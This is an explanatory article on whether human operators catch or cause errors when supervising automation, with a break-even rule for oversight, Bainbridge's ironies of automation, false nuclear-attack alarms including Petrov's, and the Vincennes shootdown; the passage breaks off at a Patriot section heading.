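# Human Operators and Automation in High-Consequence Systems: How Often They Caught Errors and How Often They Caused Them

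## What counts as catching an error and what counts as causing one

In human supervision of automation, a machine does most of a job while a person watches, ready to step in. Pilots supervise autopilots this way, control-room crews supervise reactors, soldiers supervise air-defence systems that pick out targets, and nurses check the doses that a cabinet or pump delivers. That person is the operator, as distinct from the people who designed the machine, bought it or manage the site. Operators have sometimes stopped a machine from causing a disaster. They have also let machine errors pass, and have occasionally caused damage that the machine would have avoided.

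People have disagreed for more than forty years about whether human operators make automated systems safer. *Ironies of Automation* (Strauch, 2017), a retrospective on the 1983 paper of the same name, traces much of the argument to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States. Investigators listed operator errors among the causes, and managers, designers and regulators called for removing operators from such systems. Researchers replied that this would make matters worse. The dispute has since extended to artificial intelligence. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, while *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that overseers can fail to detect wrong outputs and can also introduce errors. "Operator error" can mean either failing to catch an error or causing one, and an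 accident supports quite different conclusions depending on which happened.

### Four outcomes

Take a machine whose output is either right or wrong, and an operator who either accepts that output or overrides it.

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | Routine success | False override |
| **Machine wrong** | Missed catch | Catch |

An operator makes a catch, or save, by correcting an error, including a colleague's, before it does harm. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov made a catch in 1983 when he judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. In 2003, crews of Patriot air-defence batteries failed to catch an error when they accepted a wrong identification and shot down allied aircraft.

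The cruise ship Royal Majesty is a clearer example of a missed catch. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew failed to intervene while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground (Lee and See, 2004, *Trust in Automation*). Lee and See also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Rejecting the controller was a false override whenever the controller was right and the operator's setting was worse. False overrides are one kind of introduced error, which is anything an operator does or misreads that makes the outcome worse than it would have been with the machine alone.

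Researchers use other names for the same cells. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Older terms are misuse and disuse. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) note in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, that operators often do both.

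Two habits in particular lead to missed catches. Automation complacency is monitoring a usually reliable machine less than the task needs, so that its failures go unnoticed. Automation bias is relying on the machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, which divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong prompt. A commission error counts as a missed catch, like an omission error, if the machine would have acted on the same wrong prompt unattended, even though it may seem to be the operator's doing.

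### The comparison with the machine alone

We can distinguish a missed catch from an introduced error by working out what the machine would have done without the operator. The Royal Majesty would still have drifted off course with nobody on the bridge, so the crew's presence neither increased nor reduced the danger. A missed catch therefore doesn't show that the system would have been safer without the crew. This test identifies cause but doesn't settle blame, since a crew can be negligent for missing what it had a duty to see.

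That reasoning can mislead because it assumes the machine would have been running anyway, when the organisation may have switched it on only because a nominal supervisor was in place. Gaube and colleagues describe badly designed oversight that creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility but no real power to prevent harm. In such a case, having a supervisor contributed to the accident, even though nothing the supervisor did made the outcome worse.

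Most definitions of effective oversight compare outcomes with oversight to outcomes without it. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) defines oversight as effective if it reliably reduces the risks otherwise associated with using the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) likewise says that oversight should go beyond a formal sign-off and have a tangible positive impact on outcomes.

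The same performance can count as a success or a failure depending on the baseline. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were deceptive with the help of a model that was about 90% accurate. They scored 76%, which was well above chance but 13 percentage points below the roughly 89% they would have scored by always following the model. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports a similar pattern with alarm systems, where a person and an alarm together have often told real events from false ones less well than the alarm alone.

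Some studies use the unaided person as the baseline instead. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a threshold of roughly 70–75% reliability, below which an aid may leave people worse off than no aid. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) builds this baseline into its categories, which start from the person's first answer. It defines over-reliance as switching from a correct first answer to the machine's wrong one. Such a switch is both a missed catch by the person, compared with the machine working alone, and an error caused by the machine, compared with the person working alone. The first comparison matters when deciding whether to have a person supervise a machine that will run anyway, and the second when deciding whether to buy the machine.

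### In the loop, on the loop, and machines that only inform

A human is in the loop if the machine cannot complete an action without that person's approval, and on the loop if the machine acts by itself and the person can only interrupt. The difference is clearest when the operator is distracted. A distracted operator in the loop delays every output, including the correct ones, while one on the loop lets every output through, so errors occur at the machine's own rate. Errors also occur at that rate when an operator in the loop approves everything by reflex.

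Many machines take no action that an operator could accept or override. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* sets out four stages that a machine may take over: acquiring information, analysing it, recommending a decision and executing an action. A machine that stops at the first or second stage only informs. Suppose that a gauge correctly shows falling pressure and the operator reads it as rising. The four-way table has no cell for this. The machine was right and the operator rejected nothing, yet the mistake entered with the person. It counts as an introduced error, and the fair baseline is what a person who read the gauge correctly would have done. (A confusing gauge may well have helped, in which case the designer shares the cause.)

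Strauch cites a 1980 paper by Wiener and Curry on flight decks, which listed crews entering incorrect data among the hazards of automation. If the machine then carries out the wrong entry exactly, it has worked as designed, so this also counts as an error the operator introduced.

### The break-even rule

A few lines of algebra show when an operator reduces the number of errors. Let the machine err on a share *p* of its outputs. Let the operator correct a wrong output with probability *d*, and spoil a correct one with probability *f*. The machine alone has an error rate of *p*. With the operator, two kinds of error remain: the machine errors that nobody corrected, *p*(1 − *d*), and the new ones, (1 − *p*)*f*. The operator helps only if

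*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f* < *p*,

which simplifies to

***p·d* > (1 − *p*)·*f*.**

If *d* is 0.5, the operator corrects half of the machine's errors. When the machine is wrong one time in ten (*p* = 0.1), the operator can spoil up to 0.056 of the correct outputs (*f*), or about one in 18, without increasing the total number of errors. When the machine is wrong one time in a thousand (*p* = 0.001), that limit drops to about 0.0005, or one in 2,000. An operator who spoils one correct output in a hundred would therefore reduce the first machine's errors from 100 to 59 per thousand outputs, but raise the second machine's from 1 to about 10.5.

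The rule can also be written as *d*/*f* > (1 − *p*)/*p*. For the better machine, the operator must be more than 999 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one. Few people could manage that by general alertness. They would need evidence that the machine lacks, or the machine's errors would have to be of a kind that looks absurd to a person.

The value of *d* is easy to overestimate, because catching an error takes several steps. *Understanding human management of automation errors* (McBride, Rogers and Fisk, 2013) divides the work into detecting the error, understanding it and correcting it. An operator who succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes all three only 51% of the time. People can also reject a wrong answer without finding the right one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who rejected an incorrect AI suggestion on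 a set of low-confidence items gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time. Risk analysts measure failures instead of catches, using a human error probability (the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task on one occasion) and a recovery failure probability (the share of errors, by people or machines, that nobody corrects). If the operator is the only check on the machine, the recovery failure probability for the machine's errors is 1 − *d*.

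*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports an experiment with an aid that recommended manoeuvres. Participants followed 75.3% of its correct recommendations and 56.6% of its wrong ones. If every rejection of a wrong recommendation counts as a correction and every rejection of a correct one as a spoiled output, *d* is 0.434 and *f* is 0.247. At these rates, participants would have reduced errors only if the aid had been wrong more than about 36% of the time.

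Telling operators to be more suspicious tends to raise *d* and *f* together. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence seems to warrant stepping in. An operator who steps in on thinner evidence catches more errors but also spoils more correct outputs. Catching more errors without spoiling more correct outputs requires better information or greater skill. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) defends the variability of human performance as an asset that training, procedures and automation all depend on. Operators can catch errors only if they are free to depart from what the machine proposes, and that freedom also makes false overrides possible.

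### When one error is far worse than another

So far every error has counted the same. Let *M* be the harm from a machine error that goes through, and *S* the harm from a correct output that the operator spoils. The operator now reduces expected harm only if

***p·d·M* > (1 − *p*)·*f·S*.**

In a missile-warning system, the machine's error is a false alarm that could start a nuclear war, and the operator's error is to doubt a real warning and delay the response. If the first were a thousand times worse, a figure chosen only for illustration, then with *p* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.5 the tolerable *f* would rise from 0.0005 to about 0.5. An operator who wrongly doubted nearly half of the correct outputs would still be worth having. In other systems, the operator's error may be the worse one. If switching off a correctly running emergency system does a hundred times more harm than leaving a faulty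 one on, then with the same *d*, the tolerable *f* falls to about 0.0006 even when the machine is wrong one time in ten. The ratio of harms can't be derived from the algebra, and people who disagree about a human veto may be disagreeing mostly about that ratio.

It also matters which outputs the operator reviews. A hypothetical warning system makes a million checks, during which one real attack occurs. It detects the attack but also raises a false alarm on one check in a thousand. Its overall error rate is about 0.001, but about 1,000 of its 1,001 alarms are false, so *p* is about 0.999 for an operator who sees only the alarms. An operator who dismissed half the false alarms and the real one would prevent 500 errors and add one. This would reduce harm unless ignoring the real attack is more than 500 times worse than acting on a false alarm.

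Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, published an earlier criterion of this kind for choosing between a person and a machine for the same detection task. It selects whichever has the higher expected value, given each one's probabilities of misses and false alarms, the gains from right decisions and losses from wrong ones, and the prior probability of a failure. The break-even rule applies instead when a person is added to a machine, which is the more common arrangement in the cases that follow.

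### Bainbridge's ironies

The calculations above treat *d* as a fixed property of the operator, but Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation itself gradually reduces it. Bainbridge, a psychologist writing mainly about industrial process plants, started with designers who consider operators unreliable and try to eliminate them. These designers automate whatever they understand well enough and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, above all taking over when conditions become abnormal.

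The operator then gets no practice at those tasks. An experienced controller moves a process to a new level with few actions and little overshoot, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so after a long period of monitoring, an experienced controller may perform like a novice when taking over manually, usually because something is already wrong. Knowledge fades too, and operators lose track of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for the process, but a supervisor who has to act in seconds can't do this.

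People become less likely to detect rare signals the longer they watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

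Organisations install a computer because it decides better than the operator, then ask the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) raises the same difficulty, noting that many AI systems are meant to make better decisions than human experts. "Impossible" is too strong as a universal claim, and the same paper points to cases in which operators did identify errors by automated systems. The claim is most convincing where the operator has the same information as the machine but less ability to use it.

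Later evidence supports much of Bainbridge's argument, including her worry about cognitive skills, but her worry about manual skills seems to have been overdone, at least for pilots. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance* cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues in which more automation brought better routine performance and lower workload, but worse situation awareness and worse performance when people had to take over. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested airline pilots for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots' instrument scanning and manual control held up well, even among those who said they seldom practised, but that cognitive skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, suffered.

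Her argument also implies that the break-even rule is harder to satisfy. A better machine lowers *p*, which by itself lowers the limit on *f*. If the operator's chance of catching an error also falls, say from 0.5 to 0.2, the limit drops further. For a machine that errs once in a thousand outputs, it goes from one spoiled output in 2,000 to one in 5,000.

Bainbridge proposed several remedies and acknowledged their weaknesses. She argued that shutdown should be automatic where it is simple and cheap. Where failures develop within seconds, the automatic response must be reliable, and the plant should not be built if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For other cases, she suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, although a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. The most successful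 automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may therefore require the greatest investment in operator training.

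## False nuclear attack warnings and the people who disbelieved them

Bainbridge doubted that people could check the decisions of a computer installed because it decides better than they do. The Soviet Union gave its missile-warning officers almost exactly this job, and the designers of its warning satellites were proud that computers made the assessment. No country has suffered a nuclear missile attack since such systems came into use, so every warning of one has been false, and officers have so far disbelieved them in time.

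### Stanislav Petrov and the alarm of 26 September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the night shift at Serpukhov-15, a satellite control centre south of Moscow, in place of a sick colleague. Relations with the United States were poor even by Cold War standards. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that the Soviet military mistook for an American reconnaissance plane.

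Petrov's centre ran Oko, a new satellite network that watched for the hot exhaust of missiles launched from American bases. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, estimate that ground radars could give Soviet leaders about 15 minutes of warning and that Oko might extend this to 30. The centre had to validate any satellite warning before forwarding it to the main early-warning command centre.

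Shortly after midnight a klaxon sounded and the console showed one missile launch from the United States. Four more soon followed, and the system gave the warning its highest reliability rating. According to a reconstruction by Chatham House, a London policy institute, Petrov then checked readings from other Oko satellites, which agreed with the first, but could not get visual confirmation because of poor weather. Physics Today lists the lack of radar detections among his reasons for doubt, but at first this was very weak evidence, because radars would not have picked up real missiles until some minutes later.

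Petrov also doubted the alarm because he expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, launched from more than one base. He knew the military had rushed Oko into service, and he had spent weeks debugging its main computer. The top reliability rating made him more suspicious because he thought the system was technically incapable of reaching it in those conditions. He also described a gut feeling. He later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. If he meant that literally, he was still unsure whether the attack was real, and calling the alarm false made sense only because wrongly reporting an attack would have been much worse than wrongly dismissing one, as in the cost-weighted break-even rule.

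The alarm was probably caused by sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Forden and colleagues worked out that the satellite on watch, the Malmstrom missile base in Montana and the sun were in line when the alarm sounded. Each bright patch of cloud over the base could have looked like another missile plume. They call this explanation a guess, but the following year the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a second satellite in a different position, where it could not see the same reflection. One detail in Chatham House's account is hard to reconcile with the explanation, since other satellites viewing the base from different angles should not have seen the same glare.

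### How much of the Petrov story holds up

The Soviet authorities kept the incident secret until the 1990s, when a retired general, Yuri Votintsev, mentioned it in his memoirs. A semi-official Russian history also records a serious false alarm in 1983 but dates it to July. Petrov is therefore not the only source for the alarm, but nearly everything known about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later.

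Accounts differ even on what he did. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, while Chatham House says he reported a false alarm to his superiors. The difference matters because the computer may have sent the warning to the General Staff automatically. If it had, he could have changed anything only by reporting that the warning was false.

The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war also assumes that the Soviet Union would have launched missiles if he had endorsed the warning. At least three levels of command were above his centre: the headquarters of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Officers at any of them might have recognised the mistake. Roggeveen, of the Lowy Institute in Australia, objects to a documentary implying that Petrov's endorsement would have triggered a counter-strike, because the decision belonged to Soviet leaders.

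Some specialists go further and argue that those leaders would not have launched on a warning at all. Soviet plans were to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. The military was working on an option to launch during an attack, but even then it intended to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. On this view, the most drastic likely response was a preliminary command, which would have readied the forces to receive a launch order. Chatham House also describes the preliminary command as the next step, yet says that the alarm could very easily have resulted in nuclear war. Its account of the command chain doesn't support so strong a claim.

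The sceptics are probably right that war would not have followed if Petrov had reported the alarm as genuine, but they can't show that such a report would have been harmless. A preliminary command would have removed one safeguard at a very tense moment, and Forden and colleagues consider it unclear how launch authority worked at the time. Petrov did not know how his superiors would react.

Oko could not launch anything, so the output to judge is its warning, and "the machine alone" means that the warning goes up the chain of command and nobody disputes it. By that standard, Petrov caught an error.

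### Four other alarms

The same test can be applied to three other false warnings in which people doubted a machine, and to one that a person sent.

| Alarm | What started it | What contradicted it | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States, 9 November 1979** | A test scenario reached live displays | Satellites and radars showed no launches | Judged false in under 6 minutes | Catch |
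| **United States, 3 June 1980** | A faulty chip altered messages | Sensors showed nothing, and command posts saw different numbers | First denial within about 3 minutes, alert over after 33 | Catch, after a missed catch at one command post |
| **Soviet Union, 26 September 1983** | Satellites probably took sunlight for missile exhaust | Too few missiles, and known faults in a new system | Estimated 8–15 minutes for checks | Catch |
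| **Russia, 25 January 1995** | Radars took a research rocket for a possible Trident missile | Satellites saw no launches from US missile fields | About 10 minutes | Probable catch, by leaders |
| **Hawaii, 13 January 2018** | An employee took a drill for an attack | The military reported no launch | Public correction after 38 minutes | Introduced error |

In 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live displays at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that collects missile-warning data. NORAD had been using the simulation to test its computers. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD could not reproduce the failure, and its commander was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, though many accounts blame someone who loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack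 of money.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) gives Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation of the incident, which Odom sent to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, for the president to read. The NORAD display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. Officers at two other command centres noticed such contradictions within a minute, because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that low tensions encouraged scepticism from the start.

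Catching the error did not prevent every reaction. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Brown assured President Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Forden and colleagues describe missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing to launch. Brown had an obvious interest in reassuring the president, though his report is closer to the event than theirs.

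In 1980, NORAD continually sent a filler message to other command posts to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A chip worth less than 50 cents began replacing some zeros with twos. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200.

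*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and displays at different posts showed different attacks. NORAD's staff had no display showing what their computers were sending to everyone else.

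Even so, the alert lasted more than half an hour. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the sequence from declassified records. Two minutes after the first display, the duty controller at Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD issued an all-clear a minute later, and at 2:40 it again judged the information false. At 2:49 an officer at the Pentagon nevertheless convened a more senior conference. As part of that procedure, the airborne command post of US forces in the Pacific took off. The conference ended at 2:57.

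Hart and Goldwater concluded that the human part of the system had worked, since people prevented any irrevocable step. They considered the order to the bomber crews prudent, because bombers had only minutes to escape a real attack. The 2023 reconstruction concludes the opposite, that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", because officers kept following checklists after they had good evidence that nothing was happening. Both conclusions fit the record, but they concern different actions. Nobody came close to launching missiles, so the officers caught the error where it mattered most. But the duty controller had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, and followed them just as an automatic relay would have. The order to start engines was therefore a failure to catch the error, though it did little harm and could be reversed.

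Strategic Air Command sent its crews out again on 6 June, while NORAD was deliberately running the same configuration to reproduce the fault. Afterwards, commanders changed the procedure so that, under most conditions, the duty officer would first compare NORAD's data with the independent data direct from the sensors, which had already been available on a neighbouring display.

In 1995, scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from an island off Norway to study the Northern Lights. Russian radars picked it up. Forden and colleagues show that it resembled a Trident, the American submarine-launched missile, in its speed, its altitude and the sequence in which it shed its parts. The rocket was heading away from Russia, but it crossed the path that missiles from the main US fields would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion there could have blinded Russian radars just before a larger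 attack. Norway had given notice of the launch, but, as NTI's *When Yeltsin Reached for the Nuclear Briefcase* recounts, the message never made it up the chain of command.

Russian satellites monitored the American missile fields and would have detected a mass launch there. Russian leaders could not use them to rule out an attack from submarines in the Atlantic or Pacific. This may be why they reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. A Trident attack from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow in less time.

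President Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The Nuclear Museum also quotes former CIA director James Woolsey, who told Congress that there had been some sort of alert but not a full strategic one. A former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) disputes this, citing sources who said that officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake. Russia has never released the official details. The radars detected a real rocket but misidentified it, so declining to act on the alarm counts as catching an error. As far as anyone outside Russia knows, political and military leaders deserve the credit, since no record shows a radar operator disputing the alarm.

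In 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency ran an unannounced drill at a shift change, and one employee mistook the recorded message for a real warning. The recording included both a statement that it was an exercise and the words "this is not a drill". The employee selected the live alert, confirmed the choice at a software prompt, and at 8:07 a.m. sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. No warning sensor had malfunctioned, and the agency did not require a second person to approve the alert.

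The US military told the agency within minutes that there was no missile, but the agency had not prepared a message for cancelling a false alert and took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. The false alert was an introduced error, specifically a wrong data entry, rather than a false override, and the drill's design made that mistake more likely.

### Independent evidence and prior doubts

In 1979 and 1980, officers disbelieved the warnings because sensors showed no attack. Noticing that two displays disagreed was easier than working out independently that the computer was wrong. Russian leaders in 1995 had partial evidence of the same kind. Petrov had almost none when he decided the warning was false, and relied on a belief about how the United States would start a war.

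Petrov's belief that a real attack would be massive served him well, but it would have been a poor general rule. In 1979 NORAD's display showed a mass attack that was only a simulation, and an officer following the rule would have believed it. In 1995 the radars showed a single rocket, and the fear was that one missile might blind the defenders before a larger attack. An officer who dismissed every small attack would miss such a strike. Independent sensors protect against both mistakes, provided that they don't share the same fault and that they cover the area missiles would come from.

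### A record without a true attack or a fatal mistake

None of these officers faced a real attack, so their record cannot show how often they would have dismissed one. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences that officers called between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America. An officer who declared every one harmless would have been right each time. For the break-even rule, the alarms therefore provide some evidence about *d*, the chance of correcting a wrong warning, but none about *f*, the chance of rejecting a correct one.

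The officers don't seem to have been simply dismissive. Bomber crews started their engines, and in March 1980 officers convened a senior conference over four real Soviet missiles, which turned out to be part of a training exercise. But frequent false alarms can make people less cautious. After the 1979 alarm, the State Department adviser Marshal Shulman complained of "complacency" about handling false alarms. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same controllers could have coped with a genuine attack that followed a burst of stray data, but found no answer.

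The record also can't include a false alarm that started a nuclear war no one survived to document. Suppose that ten serious false alarms each had a 10% chance of starting such a war. The world would survive all ten about 35% of the time, and historians would then find that officers had rejected every alarm. They would find the same if each chance had been 1%. A perfect record is therefore weaker evidence of the officers' reliability than it seems.

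The record is still of some use, because people who believed a false warning would usually have stopped short of a launch, as the order to the bomber crews did, and such mistakes leave documents. But those documents are incomplete. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false data generated by its own equipment, though its spokesmen thought this happened two or three times a year. Political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the American false alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

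Air-defence crews make similar judgements about smaller threats, often with less time. When they believe a false warning, they may shoot down an aircraft, but investigators can still find out why.

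## Air-defence shootdowns: Vincennes, Patriot and later cases

Air-defence crews decide whether an object on a radar display is hostile, often within a minute or two. They can kill civilians or allies if they fire by mistake, or be killed themselves if they wrongly hold fire. In the best-documented case of a mistaken shootdown, computer tapes preserved most of the data the system had when the crew made its error.

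### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser's Aegis combat system used radar and computers to track many aircraft at once and guide missiles towards them. Aegis did not identify aircraft types, and its operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. They had to judge what an aircraft was from its course, speed and altitude, and from the code its transponder sent in reply to a radio query.

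Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian military. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and US commanders had warned of possible attacks over the 4 July holiday. The airliner flew towards the ship and did not answer its radio warnings. The captain, Will Rogers, first heard of it as a possible threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire.

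Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, whose report the US Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

| | What the data showed | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| **Altitude** | A steady climb, to about 11,000 feet at 15 miles from the ship and 12,950 feet at firing | A descent over the last 15 miles or so, to about 7,800 feet at firing |
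| **Speed** | About 380 knots | About 445 knots and rising |
| **Transponder** | Mode III, code 6760, from takeoff to impact | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| **Position** | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles from its centre line | Leaving the airway for an attack position |

The tapes did not record what Rogers or his chief air-warfare adviser had displayed on their consoles, so nobody can establish which numbers they looked at.

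The belief that the aircraft was an F-14 began with a real signal from another source. The ship's identification supervisor selected the airliner as it took off and queried it through a separate device. His selection followed the airliner, but the area the device queried stayed over the airport until someone moved it by hand, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds. The device received a Mode II reply with code 1100. Mode II codes are military, and intelligence reports had linked 1100 to Iranian F-14s, so the supervisor announced an F-14. Fogarty's team concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, since atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day.

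Other checks failed. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator had a sailor look for the aircraft in the airline timetable, and the sailor reported that no such flight existed. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was 27 minutes late. One officer jumped up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

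The reports of a descent are more puzzling because no data from the ship's sensors supported them. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, who passed updates to the commanders over an internal voice circuit. His own display would have shown the aircraft climbing. Rogers's adviser passed the reports on without looking at the readout in front of him, and later explained that he had worked with these people and had no reason to doubt them. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Several crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, and the airliner did pass through that altitude, but 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

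### Stress and expectation, or bad displays?

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony and the tapes disagreed. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who have settled on an explanation unconsciously reject or distort evidence that doesn't fit it. Conditions in the control room favoured this. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship had turned so violently to aim the other that books and equipment were thrown onto the floor. The tactical information coordinator was convinced he was watching an F-14. He also thought the officer coordinating air defence was inexperienced and weak, so he warned the commanders himself at every gap in the conversation, and by the end he was shouting.

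The inquiry also accepted that someone might simply have confused range with altitude. The coordinator recalled calling out figures at each mile as the aircraft closed from 11 miles. Anyone who took 11, 10 and 9 for thousands of feet would have thought it was diving.

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, puts more of the blame on the design of Aegis. The commanders' large screens could not show live altitude. The smaller readouts gave altitude as a number but did not show whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare readings taken at different moments. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, recalls pressing for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s and eventually screaming at his boss about it. Ding also cites later studies that attribute the crew's mistakes to information overload and unwieldy displays rather than a shared delusion.

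Another part of the design argument concerns track numbers, the labels that ships use when they share radar data. Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474. Aegis may then have automatically changed the label to 4131, the number that a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had given the same aircraft. On this account, the system soon reused 4474 for an American naval aircraft landing on a carrier far away. Anyone on Vincennes who then asked about 4474 would have received details of the descending naval aircraft instead of the airliner, which was climbing.

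Fogarty's team ruled out a mix-up of track numbers, but their own timeline gives some support for one. About two minutes before the missiles struck, an operator called up track number 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away. It was flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew wrongly reported for the airliner. Its altitude, 11,900 feet, fits less well. The coordinator who reported the descent most insistently also remembered the number changing to 4131 while the airliner was still more than 30 miles away. So a mix-up might explain the wrong speed, but it probably doesn't explain why he thought the airliner was descending.

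### Did the misreading bring down the airliner?

In both accounts, Aegis had correct data about the airliner, but people came to believe something different. The Vincennes shootdown was therefore mainly a case of people introducing an error. Because Aegis only provided information about the aircraft, the crew's performance is fairly compared with that of a crew that read the data correctly.

USS Sides allows a rough version of that comparison. Its captain saw an altitude of 11,000 feet and decided the aircraft was no threat, based on its course relative to his ship, the lack of radar emissions, past experience, and what an F-14 could do to a ship. Two of his crew had already concluded that it was a regular flight carrying pilgrims. They remembered reporting this to the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, but he did not remember hearing it. The comparison somewhat favours Sides, because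 the aircraft was not flying straight at the frigate.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether the misreading mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one report was decisive. He thought that Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as hostile even without the F-14 label, because it was unidentified, had taken off from a military airfield, was closing on a ship in combat and was ignoring warnings.

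The sequence of events counts somewhat against Crowe's view. When Rogers announced that he would fire at 20 miles, he had already been told that the aircraft was an F-14, was approaching and would not answer. He held fire because it was emitting no radar signals. He then received reports that it was diving at increasing speed, and afterwards decided to fire. But the aircraft was also nearing the range at which an F-14 could have launched a missile, so nobody can say whether the reports or the range led to his decision.

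If Crowe was right, the misreading mattered less than treating the airliner's silence as a sign of hostility. The ship's warnings addressed an "unidentified" or "Iranian" aircraft on a certain course and speed, and Fogarty's team judged them ambiguous because a pilot might not realise they were meant for him. The airliner's pilot was probably too busy after takeoff to monitor the distress frequency. The investigators, who were judging their own service, recommended no disciplinary action, and Crowe held Iran principally responsible. The warnings described Vincennes as being in international waters, but Ding places the ship inside Iranian waters.

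### The Patriot and the RAF Tornado

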